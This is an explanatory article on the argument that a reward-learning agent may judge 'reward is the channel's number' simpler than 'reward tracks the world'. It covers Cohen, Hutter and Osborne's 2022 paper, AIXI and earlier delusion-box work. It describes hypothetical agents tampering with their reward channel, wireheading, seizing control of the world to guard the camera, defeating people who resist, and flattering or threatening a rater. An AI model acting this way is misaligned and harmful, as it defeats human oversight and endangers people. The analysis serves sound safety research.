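# The description-length argument that a reward-signal hypothesis is simpler than a world-state hypothesis

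## What are the two hypotheses, and how is their simplicity measured?

The description-length argument, from the theory of artificial intelligence, is about how a learning agent will explain the rewards it receives. The agent could adopt the world-state hypothesis, that reward depends on some fact about the world, such as how well a task has gone, or the reward-signal hypothesis, that reward is whatever number comes through the channel that reports that fact. According to the argument, the reward-signal hypothesis takes fewer bits to write as a computer program, so an agent that prefers short programs will tend to favour it and will then have a reason to interfere with the channel. The argument draws on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published in AI Magazine in 2022, and on reasoning about AIXI, an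 idealised agent that Hutter devised around 2000.

### Learning what reward depends on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, must choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over the long run. At each step the agent outputs an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a numerical score for how things turn out. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide two untested treatments among a population of patients to cure the most people. The choice of treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. The only way to find out which treatment works is to treat people and watch the results.

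A chess program avoids much of this ignorance because its programmers can supply the rules of chess as code. Nobody has such code for the real world, as Cohen points out in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. An agent acting in the real world has to learn both how the world responds to its actions and which features of the world its reward depends on.

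Cohen's example assumes a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. This sets aside the problem that any real report of how well the world is going could be mistaken. A camera points at the box, and software converts the camera's image into a number and passes it to the agent, whose algorithm treats that number as reward. The hope is that an agent that learns to increase the number will do so by making the world better.

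Cohen argues that the agent's program has to select actions using its past actions and observations. He has seen no convincing proposal for where in such a program an English instruction to make the world better would go, though he does not think it impossible. So some physical system has to carry the number from the box to the agent. The camera, the software and the cable between them form this channel, and the reward signal is the number that physically reaches the agent at the end of it.

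### Two explanations of the same record

Suppose the agent has run for some time and nothing has come between the box and the camera. Under the world-state hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. More generally, some fact in the world determines the reward, and the channel normally reports that fact. Under the signal hypothesis, reward equals the number the channel reports, whatever the box displays. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.

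The world-state hypothesis is $r_t = b_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $b_t$ is the number on the box. The signal hypothesis is $r_t = c_t$, where $c_t$ is the number the channel reports. As long as the channel works, $b_t = c_t$ at every step, so both hypotheses fit the whole record perfectly. They predict different rewards only under tampering, which means acting on the channel so that the reported number no longer matches the fact it was meant to report. Cohen's example is a sheet of paper with a different number on it, placed between the box and the camera.

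| Situation | Box displays | Camera reads | Reward on the world-state hypothesis | Reward on the signal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the box | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper marked "1" in the way | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

An agent that has never tampered or seen anyone else tamper has no record of the bottom row. Unlike the agent, someone who built the apparatus knows how that row would turn out, because the cable carries the camera's number.

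Considering only two hypotheses is a simplification. Cohen mentions another, in which reward equals the number in the wire after the software has processed the image, and a further hypothesis could equate reward with the value in a particular memory cell. Each hypothesis refers to a different point along the channel, and distinguishing any two would require tampering somewhere between their points.

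The same two kinds of hypothesis arise in an example without magic. In an informal argument in an appendix to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) imagined an operator in Oxford who scores an agent's behaviour by typing in numbers. One hypothesis the agent could hold combines a very detailed model of the real world with the statement that reward equals whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in the modelled Oxford. A more benign hypothesis combines a similarly detailed model with the statement that reward equals how satisfied the modelled operators are.

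Their example shows that a hypothesis of this sort has two parts. The world model predicts how the world and the agent's observations respond to its actions. The reward rule gives the reward, once the world model has done its work. In the Oxford pair the world models can be identical, and all of the disagreement sits in the reward rules. (Cohen and Hutter themselves use "world-model" for both parts together.)

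### Two senses of "reward"

Cohen uses "reward" to mean whatever the agent is trying to maximise. The two hypotheses may puzzle an engineer who uses the word to mean the reward signal, which is the number the channel delivers to the agent. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggests avoiding the word for a while because people mean different things by it. In his usage, the incoming numbers are observations that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. An agent can have a great deal of this evidence and still be uncertain what the goal is, which is how it can have hypotheses about its own reward.

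Cohen, for example, would describe a certain chess program as believing that reward comes from winning. Someone else might object that the program has no views about reward and just wants to win. Cohen replies that the two descriptions are equivalent, but he prefers his own because it shows how strong a built-in bias the program must have towards one account of its goal.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses separate symbols for the two senses of reward. A true utility function $u^*$ assigns to each state $s$ of the world an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$, which the agent never receives. The agent instead receives $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ is a "self-delusion" function that depends on the state. While the sensor works properly, $d_s$ does not change the inner reward. If the agent rigs the sensor so that it always reports 1, $d_s$ turns every inner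 reward into 1. In the box example, $\check{r}$ is the number on the box and $r$ is the number the agent receives, and tampering leads to a state where $d_s$ changes the number.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a very small example. The agent moves around a grid, and one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number available, about $10^{16}$, which is more than it can get anywhere else on the grid. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, a name that *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces to laboratory rats that neglected food to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres.

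### From bits to odds

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. Here that ratio is 1, because both hypotheses fit the past equally well. A million more rewards through a channel that no one has tampered with would leave the odds unchanged, so the odds depend only on the prior, the weight that each hypothesis has before any data come in.

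The description-length argument uses a prior based on simplicity. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that expresses it in a fixed programming language. For a string of symbols the corresponding quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines as

$$C_U(x) = \min_q \{\ell(q) : U(q) = x\}.$$

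Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. A string of a million zeros has a short description because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such description. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter strings, so there are too few shorter programs for every $n$-bit string to have one.

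Ray Solomonoff turned this measure of simplicity into a prior in the 1960s. One way to understand the result, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* sets out, is to picture someone who writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit and then runs it. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits has a chance of $2^{-\ell}$ of coming up. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the chance that a program written in this way produces output beginning with $x$. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025),

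$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x^*$ stands for any string that starts with $x$. Every program that fits stays in the sum, however clumsy it is, but each extra bit of length halves its contribution. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the prior as a belief that simple explanations are likelier to be correct than complex ones. The numbers also depend on the choice of $U$, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices make the prior "dogmatic".

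If one program is shorter than another by a length gap of $k$ bits, the prior odds in its favour are $2^k$ to 1. A gap of 1 bit gives odds of 2 to 1, and 10 bits gives 1,024 to 1. At 20 bits the odds are about a million to 1, and at 30 bits about a billion to 1. Thirty bits is slightly less than the 32 bits that four characters take up in an ordinary computer file.

The claim about the difference in length has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the signal hypothesis is shorter than every world-state hypothesis that fits the data. The weak version is that the signal hypothesis is not so much longer that a rational agent would ignore it. Cohen gives a clear case where the difference is too large for the agent to act on. An agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than its rival, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not bother to test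 which is right. Under the universal prior, those odds correspond to a difference of about 30 bits. An agent that cares about a much longer future could have reason to consider a hypothesis with even worse odds.

### AIXI, term by term

AIXI is what results from giving the universal prior to an agent that plans. No computer can run it exactly, so it serves as an ideal to reason about. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it picks its action $a_k$ at step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps. Write $e_t$ for the observation and the reward $r_t$ that arrive together at step $t$, and write $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for the full sequences from step 1 to step $m$. The rule is then

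$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \, [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum in the formula runs over programs $q$. Each program takes the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, outputs a full sequence of observations and rewards, $e_1$ to $e_m$, and has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ from the universal prior. The first part of that sequence has already happened, so a program that gets any past observation or reward wrong is permanently removed from the sum. AIXI learns only by this elimination. The programs are deterministic, but Hutter notes that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the formula also covers noise.

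The bracket $[r_k + \dots + r_m]$, to the left of the programs, is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. It is the only part of the formula that contains a goal. The alternating maxima and sums further left cover every possible future. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe and receive next, in proportion to the weight of the programs that predict it. Each maximum is taken over the agent's possible actions, on the assumption that it will choose the best one. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

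A small calculation shows how the length gap enters into a choice. Let AIXI be at its final step, with 0.4 on the box and only two programs left. One behaves as the world-state hypothesis requires. The other behaves as the signal hypothesis requires and is 10 bits longer. If the agent leaves the camera alone, both programs predict a reward of 0.4. If it holds up a paper marked "1", the shorter program still predicts 0.4 and the longer one predicts 1. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the expected reward from holding up the paper is

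$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1024}{1025} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{1025} \approx 0.4006.$$

So AIXI holds up the paper if it loses no reward by doing so, even though the odds are about a thousand to one against this doing any good. If it lost even 0.001 of reward, it would decide the other way. With a gap of 30 bits, the advantage of holding up the paper shrinks to less than a billionth, and almost any loss would outweigh it. The example uses a single step and two programs, and a longer future would put more reward at stake, but it shows why the size of the gap matters as well as its direction.

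### Where the two hypotheses are in AIXI

AIXI has only programs that turn actions into observations and rewards, and nothing in its formula corresponds to a belief labelled "reward is what the camera reads". Hutter remarks that "any ontology is implicit in these programs". A program need not contain a variable for the box or the camera, and two programs that make the same predictions may work entirely differently inside.

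AIXI also lacks the room for doubt that Cohen's sense of "reward" allows. The bracket fixes its goal as the sum of the numbers it receives, so the two senses of the word coincide. AIXI can still be uncertain about how those numbers will behave. A program on the world-state side predicts that the incoming number will keep matching the box even with a paper in front of the camera, which is false of the apparatus but consistent with everything the agent has seen. A variant of AIXI could have a different goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories, and allows for environments that output no rewards.

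The camera and the cable are part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call AIXI "dualistic", meaning that it stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. The programs therefore also have to predict everything that happens to the reward number before it reaches AIXI.

Each hypothesis is best understood as a class of programs that fit the record so far, and a program's class depends on what it predicts under tampering. Given a sequence of actions that would in fact put a paper in front of the camera, programs in the signal hypothesis output the number on the paper as the reward. Programs in the world-state hypothesis output the number on the box, which they must keep computing while it is out of the camera's view. Many programs belong to neither class, such as one in which the reward equals the number on the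 box until step one million and is zero from then on.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as assigning prior probabilities to environments and reward functions, with simpler ones exponentially more likely. In Hutter's formula, one program outputs both the observations and the rewards, so their lengths are counted together, not separately as that description might suggest. The reward rule can reuse code that the world model already needs, so it can add fewer bits to the program than it would take to write on its own.

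The weight of a class is the sum of the weights of its members. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a corresponding lower bound for strings. The universal prior of $x$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$, because that program is one term in the sum. Likewise, a class weighs at least as much as its shortest member, and the other members can raise the total well above that. Eight programs that are each three bits longer than a rival together weigh exactly as much as the rival. The gap in length between the two hypotheses' shortest programs therefore gives a fair estimate of the odds between them only if neither class has many more slightly longer programs than the other.

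## What did the 2022 paper claim about simplicity?

The argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) requires only that the agent take the signal hypothesis seriously enough to test it, not that this hypothesis be the shorter one. The paper has two published abstracts, and neither mentions simplicity or program length. According to one, an agent that receives a large reward "may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself". According to the other, the agent "may hypothesize" this and, "given a few assumptions", will meet a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal.

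### The six assumptions

Cohen goes through the assumptions in order in the Hear This Idea interview. There are six, all about very advanced agents.

1. To act well in an unfamiliar environment, the agent must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. People can think of both the signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis, so the agent will think of both too.
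2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. If two hypotheses are both plausible and a test is cheap, it will therefore want to find out which is right.
3. The agent does not consider the world-state hypothesis far more plausible in advance than the signal hypothesis. It therefore has a real uncertainty to resolve.
4. Testing costs little. The agent will therefore run an experiment, such as putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera, and the result will lead it to pursue the number that the camera reads.
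5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions could probably take over the world. That would give it a way to protect the camera from anyone who might interfere.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. People who try to stop the agent will therefore probably fail.

Assumptions one to four lead to the tampering described in the paper's title. The other two lead from tampering to catastrophe, and neither depends on the simplicity of hypotheses. The game Cohen has in mind is a contest over energy, which the agent would use to guard its camera and people would want to use to grow food.

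Cohen illustrates the need for hypotheses with an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games fifty times. To do well overall, it has to use its early plays of each game to work out what earns points. He is more cautious about rational planning, because he has designed an agent that lacks it. That agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its reasonably plausible models predicts, so it tends to avoid anything new, including experiments. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce rational planners unless someone made a special effort to avoid them.

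### How plausible does the signal hypothesis have to be?

In the interview, Cohen first says of assumption three that the two hypotheses are probably going to be "comparably plausible". He then weakens this to the claim that the agent will not consider the world-state hypothesis "way more plausible a priori". The weaker assumption would hold if the signal hypothesis were much more plausible than the world-state hypothesis, equally plausible or somewhat less plausible.

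For an agent with a universal prior, this is the weak claim. Let $L_s$ and $L_w$ be the lengths in bits of the shortest signal hypothesis and the shortest world-state hypothesis that fit the record. The strong claim is that $L_s < L_w$, and the weak claim is that

$$L_s - L_w < k,$$

where $k$ is the largest length gap at which the agent would still think a test worthwhile. The value of $k$ depends on how cheap the test is and how much future reward is at stake, but it is positive whenever the agent would test a hypothesis that it thinks less likely than not. The strong claim then implies the weak one, and the weak one can be true without it.

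Cohen usually speaks of "inductive bias", meaning any tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before the data distinguish them. A preference for short programs is only one such bias, so assumption three could hold for an agent that does not measure description length.

In the calculation for AIXI's final step, the signal hypothesis was 10 bits longer. The strong claim was therefore false, but AIXI still held up the sheet of paper as long as it lost no reward by doing so. If the signal hypothesis were 1,000 bits longer, the odds against it would be about $10^{301}$ to 1, and no realistic amount of future reward would justify a test that sacrificed even a little reward. Showing that the world-state hypothesis is slightly shorter therefore refutes the strong claim but not the 2022 argument. To refute assumption three, a critic has to show that the world-state hypothesis is much shorter.

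The argument can assume so little because the prior only has to lead the agent to run the experiment. Once the agent holds up the paper and receives the number written on it, it discards the world-state hypothesis, and the original odds no longer matter. An agent that never experimented and acted on its most likely hypothesis would tamper only if that was the signal hypothesis, so the strong claim would matter for that agent. Readers who attribute the strong claim to the 2022 paper in effect ignore the experiment.

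Cohen's examples support the weaker reading. He says in the interview that an agent that only plays chess would find the intended explanation, that reward comes from winning, "way simpler" than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates the game. The difference would be so great that a rational agent would spend no time on testing. Cohen offers chess as a setting where assumption three fails and the argument does not apply. It would be a counterexample if the paper had claimed that the signal hypothesis is always shorter.

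He says that the signal hypothesis is no longer "very expensive" to represent for agents that have to deal with computers and cameras anyway. A hypothesis can be simple to represent and still be more complex than its rival. Cohen and Hutter express the same idea in everyday terms in their article for The Conversation, writing that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world should consider both possibilities plausible.

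Cohen was more explicit in a 2023 online comment. He wrote that even if an agent found the intended reading considerably more plausible, it would probably consider tampering worth trying just in case, as long as the test had little downside and the agent had a long horizon. He has also written that assumption three only rules out a bias against the signal hypothesis so large that the agent would dismiss it without evidence. The assumption does not posit a bias towards that hypothesis.

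Cohen expects the assumption to hold for reasons of competence as much as description length. In the interview, he discusses an agent that has always earned its reward by reaching a star at the right-hand edge of the screen and then enters a level where the star is on the left. A capable agent would try whichever explanation it found more plausible, the star or the edge, and change its behaviour according to the result. An agent already certain of one explanation, when its experience fitted both, would do worse, and Cohen expects that such certainty would limit how advanced it could become.

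This is a good reason to expect an agent to be open-minded about stars and edges, but a weaker reason to expect the same about reward channels. An agent could be open-minded about almost everything and still have a strong bias against one narrow class of hypotheses, in which reward follows the channel even under tampering. This bias would not hurt its performance on any task where the channel worked properly. A universal prior has no such bias, though a designer might try to add one.

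Cohen considers an interviewer's suggestion to put sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Someone would have to tell it through a physical signal, such as a button. The world-state hypothesis would stay the same, but the signal hypothesis would become slightly more complex, because under it reward would now equal the camera's number except when someone presses the button, when it would have some other value. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add enough complications of this kind that the agent no longer considered the signal hypothesis, and he would like people to investigate. He describes the aim as a "huge inductive bias" against that hypothesis, so making the world-state hypothesis only a few bits shorter would not be enough.

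### The problem of distal content

Cohen took the names "proximal" and "distal" from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. The problem is part of a wider question about how mental states can be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a desire for chocolate. Philosophers want to explain what makes that desire about chocolate.

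Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives an example of the difficulty with distance. Light from a snake makes a snake-shaped impression on the retina, and the impression causes a state in the brain. Most people would say this state represents the snake, but it is not obvious why it doesn't represent the impression, which is a nearer cause. Appealing only to the state's normal causes will not explain which one it represents, since the snake and the impression normally occur together.

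The number on the magic box corresponds to the snake, and the number the camera reads corresponds to the impression on the retina. In their first abstract, Cohen and colleagues call these the "referent" and the "message". The ambiguity exists because the nearer and farther causes normally occur together, and it would exist even if every candidate hypothesis were equally simple.

The two problems differ, however. Philosophers who discuss the snake generally accept that the brain state represents it and try to explain why. Cohen and colleagues cannot assume that their agent will take its reward to depend on the state of the world, because the agent has to work out for itself what the reward depends on and may conclude that it is the message.

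Philosophical solutions do not transfer easily either. Garson is responding to a 2018 proposal by the philosopher Peter Schulte, who holds that a perceptual state can represent a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces that state. For example, such a mechanism keeps an object's apparent size steady while its image on the retina grows or shrinks. Garson raises three objections. One is that a core part of the proposal is only a more restrictive version of an idea Fred Dretske published in 1986.

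In the box example, the proposal would exclude some of the nearer candidates. The camera's image changes with distance and lighting while the software still reads 0.4, so no single pattern of pixels matches the reward. But the number the software produces matches the reward perfectly, and that number is still part of the channel.

### Earlier arguments about the reward channel

Other researchers had already argued that agents like AIXI would seize their reward channels, and their arguments did not depend on which hypothesis was simpler. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

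Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People have other goals, so such agents will often conflict with them. Dewey's premise fixes what the agent wants, so there is no second hypothesis whose length could be compared with the first. He proposed building "value learners", which would learn an initially unknown utility function from whatever their designers specified as evidence about it. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent in a similar position, whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it can come to target the evidence itself.

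*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes the related point that reinforcement learning can steer an agent towards a task only as long as solving the task brings more reward than the agent could get otherwise. If the agent can set its own reward to the maximum, no task can bring more, however many bits it takes to describe the channel.

Ring and Orseau gave the most precise version of the earlier argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also published in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the box applies a program $d_t$ that the agent has chosen, and the agent receives the result. At first the program changes nothing. A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box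 to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

Whether it does so depends on how likely it thinks it is that the box exists. Let $P$ be that probability and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward that the agent expects if there is a box and it does not use it. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least $P \times 1$, even if it would get nothing in a world without one. If it does not try, it can expect at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, on the generous assumption that it would get full reward in every world without a box. Trying is therefore certain to be better once

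$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

With an average reward of 0.4, the threshold is 0.625. Because the estimate is unfavourable to tampering, the agent might start using the box at a probability below this.

The threshold probability is never below one half, so if the prior alone had to supply it, worlds with a delusion box would need at least as much weight as all other worlds together, which is close to the strong claim. Ring and Orseau don't need this because they assume that the agent has already explored its environment and come to consider the box as probable as the argument requires. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't yet have this evidence and must decide whether to look for it. A brief trial risks much less reward than committing permanently to the box, so a much lower probability can justify a trial.

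Ring and Orseau also allow the agent to have any prior over environments. AIXI's preference for short programs is one such prior, and their argument about reward doesn't depend on it. They do use simplicity when they discuss a different agent, whose only aim is to predict its own observations. This agent makes few mistakes in a simple environment, so it uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing new about the outside world from a box it has programmed itself.

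In the interview, Cohen says that past arguments about AI risk missed the fact that both hypotheses are viable. If the world-state hypothesis is viable, an agent could in principle be so confident of it that it never tampers. Cohen and colleagues needed assumption three to rule this out. Earlier authors did not have to rule it out, because they defined the agent's goal as the signal or assumed that the agent already knew it could control its inputs.

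## Why might the signal hypothesis take fewer bits?

The 2022 argument does not depend on the strong claim that the signal hypothesis is shorter, but there is a good case for that claim in some settings. An agent that predicts the world well must also predict its own reward channel. Specifying that reward is what the channel reports then takes only a few more bits, whereas specifying what the designers wanted could take hundreds.

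In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of a person who enters how satisfied they are into a computer. Under the world-state hypothesis, reward is the person's satisfaction, while under the signal hypothesis it is the number that arrives from the keyboard, whoever types it. Cohen notes that the person might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world.

### A shared world model and two reward rules

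Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, measured theories of physics in a way that suits this comparison. He treats a theory as two programs, one that generates the whole universe and one that extracts what a particular observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's record exactly, he selects the one with the smallest total length. The second program has to count because a program that generates every possible universe is very short but predicts nothing until someone specifies where the observer is.

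For an agent, these two programs together make up the world model $M$, and the reward rule $R$ is a further program that takes the simulated world and outputs a reward. Write $\ell(M)$ for the length of the world model and $\ell(R \mid M)$ for the bits that the rule adds once the world model is available. With $L_s$ and $L_w$ for the lengths of the signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis, as before,

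$$L_s = \ell(M) + \ell(R_s \mid M), \qquad L_w = \ell(M) + \ell(R_w \mid M).$$

The signal rule $R_s$ has to locate the channel in the simulated world and read the number there. The world-state rule $R_w$ has to locate some feature of the world and map it to a number. The world model appears in both totals and cancels, so the length gap is

$$G = L_w - L_s = (\text{locate feature} + \text{map it}) - (\text{locate channel} + \text{read it}).$$

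The strong claim is that $G$ is positive for every world-state hypothesis that fits the data, and the weak claim is that $G > -k$, with $k$ as before.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* defines exactly when a hypothesis models a feature of the world. A feature is a function from the state of the real world to a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis models that feature if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same distribution as the feature would have in the real world. This includes sequences in which the agent tampers, so a rule that matches the person's satisfaction only while nobody else touches the keyboard does not model satisfaction. The feature must also have a value at least once between any two of the agent's actions. A keyboard that delivers a number at every step meets this condition. Satisfaction changes through the day, so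 a rule about satisfaction also needs some bits to specify when to measure it.

The shortest signal hypothesis and the shortest world-state hypothesis might use different world models, in which case nothing would cancel exactly. This turns out not to matter much. Let $M_w$ be the world model in the shortest world-state hypothesis. Take out its reward rule and put the signal rule in its place. The result is a signal hypothesis that fits the data, though perhaps not the shortest one, so

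$$G \;\geq\; \ell(R_w \mid M_w) - \ell(R_s \mid M_w).$$

The strong claim therefore follows if the channel takes fewer bits to read than the feature does within the world-state hypothesis's own world model.

### The premises, and an example with numbers

The case for the strong claim rests on six premises.

1. The world model already contains the channel.
2. Pointing to the channel and reading it takes few bits.
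3. The intended feature has no short definition, even with the world model available.
4. The data are precise enough to rule out crude substitutes for the intended feature.
5. A world-state hypothesis cannot save bits by leaving the channel out, because both hypotheses must predict what the camera sees.
6. Prior weight follows length.

Suppose the world model takes 160,000 bits, which is Hutter's rough guess (20,000 bytes) for a naive program that simulates gravity and the standard model of particle physics. The remaining figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the signal rule takes 40 bits, 30 to locate the keyboard and 10 to read the number, and the world-state rule takes 300 bits, 30 to locate the person and 270 to define their satisfaction and put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

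The signal hypothesis then has 160,040 bits and the world-state hypothesis has 160,300. This 260-bit gap makes the prior odds in favour of the signal hypothesis $2^{260}$ to 1, or about $10^{78}$ to 1. The two programs differ in length by less than 0.2%, but the odds depend on the absolute difference, not the ratio. Hutter thinks the shortest program for the physics might be only a tenth as long as his guess, which would leave the odds unchanged. An agent with these odds would already be practically certain that reward was the number from the keyboard, so it would not need to experiment before it tampered.

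Locating the person and locating the keyboard cost the same in this example, so the whole gap comes from the definition of satisfaction.

### What the world model has to contain

Cohen expects the world model to include the channel because a capable agent has to deal with computers and cameras anyway. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) suggest a more general condition in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that if designers train a model to predict observations, representing progress on a task helps the model predict them only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. The same holds for anything else in the world, including the channel.

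In one example, an agent in a small grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. By visiting a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, but if it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. To predict what the agent would see after that, a model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even while fakes hide them. It also has to keep track of the fakes to predict what the agent sees now. A good world model therefore contains both the real diamonds and the altered view, and the two hypotheses differ only in whether the reward rule counts the real diamonds or the ones in the view.

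If the world model did not contain the channel, the signal rule would have to describe the keyboard, the cable and the software. This might take thousands of bits and could easily make the signal rule longer than the world-state rule, as it is for Cohen's agent that only plays chess.

However, a world-state hypothesis could use a smaller world model that leaves out the channel, even if some other good world model contains it. Suppose the agent never sees the keyboard, or anything that depends on it apart from the rewards. A simulated world with no keyboard, in which the person's satisfaction determines the reward directly, would then explain the whole record. The description of the keyboard would then add bits only to the signal hypothesis's total.

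This shortcut is not available if the agent's observations include the channel. If the agent receives the camera's pictures as well as its rewards, any program that fits the record has to generate those pictures, so it has to simulate the camera and whatever is in front of it. The same goes for an agent that has looked at its own keyboard or read the manual for the software that processes its rewards. Premise 5 therefore depends on how much the agent has seen, and becomes more plausible as the agent sees more of the world.

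### How much a pointer costs

The number of bits needed to pick out one item from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so an index of about 75 bits can pick out the Sun. Picking out Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33, so 111 bits are enough to find a particular human being in the simulated universe. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a paper about the goals that training might give a model, contains a similar estimate for concepts. If a world model already has $2^{50}$ concepts, pointing to one of them takes at most about 50 bits.

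The world model may already contain much of the code that the signal rule needs. A program that predicts the agent's observations has to find the place in the simulated world where those observations enter the agent's computer. If the rewards arrive by the same cable, the signal rule only has to read the next few digits of the same stream. A rule about satisfaction has to extract something else from a different part of the world, and the code that extracts the observations helps little with that. This is probably the best reason to think that the signal rule is short, and it applies even if the world model contains only particle physics.

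The signal rule also needs no exceptions for tampering. Everitt and colleagues observe that a camera's image normally shows whatever is in front of the camera, including a picture the agent puts there. The rule "reward is the number in the image" therefore covers normal operation and tampering in the same words.

Pointing to the reward channel would take many bits if the world model did not represent the channel compactly. For example, the agent's reward might be a complicated average of readings from thousands of sensors around a city, and the world model might simulate the sensors but not the computer that combined them. The signal rule would then have to list the sensors and specify how to combine them, which could make it longer than a rule about the pollution or traffic the sensors were meant to measure.

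### Does the intended feature have a short definition?

The world-state rule needs 300 bits for satisfaction if it has to define the concept from more basic ones. But the estimate in *Scheming AIs* applies to this rule as well. If the world model already has a concept of this person's satisfaction, the rule can point to it, and might need only 50 bits to do so. The gap would then be 10 bits, and the odds would fall from $10^{78}$ to 1 to about a thousand to 1. So premise 3 needs the clause "even with the world model available". If the agent needs the concept of satisfaction anyway to predict what people do, the difficulty of defining it in a dictionary or in the language of physics doesn't support the strong claim.

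To predict which number the person will enter, a world model has to represent whatever leads them to enter it. Their satisfaction is a large part of that, but they may also enter a higher number to be polite, or a lower one because they are tired and want to go home. The best predictor of what they type is what they are inclined to type, so the shortest pointer may lead to that inclination instead of to their satisfaction. An agent that took this inclination to be its reward would have a reason to flatter or threaten the person, though not to steal the keyboard.

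Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on how closely the world model's concepts match what the designers had in mind. If they match exactly, the rule only needs a pointer to the right concept, and the gap is small. If the designers meant something that plays little part in predicting anyone's behaviour, such as how satisfied the person would be after a year's reflection, the world model need not represent it, and the rule has to contain the full definition.

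This premise is also the hardest to check. Writing down a short definition of a feature proves that one exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can do that because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The 300-bit figure could be the length of the shortest definition found so far, and there might be an undiscovered one of 60 bits. Because the strong claim covers all world-state hypotheses that fit, a 60-bit definition would greatly reduce the gap, and one of fewer than 40 bits would refute the claim.

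### The magic box

The box that displays how good the world is does not support the strong claim, even though nobody can define how good the world is in 300 bits, and perhaps nobody can define it at all. The world-state rule does not need to include a definition. The camera sees the digits on the box, so a world model that predicts the camera's images must already contain whatever determines those digits. Both hypotheses include the bits this takes, however many there are, so they cancel.

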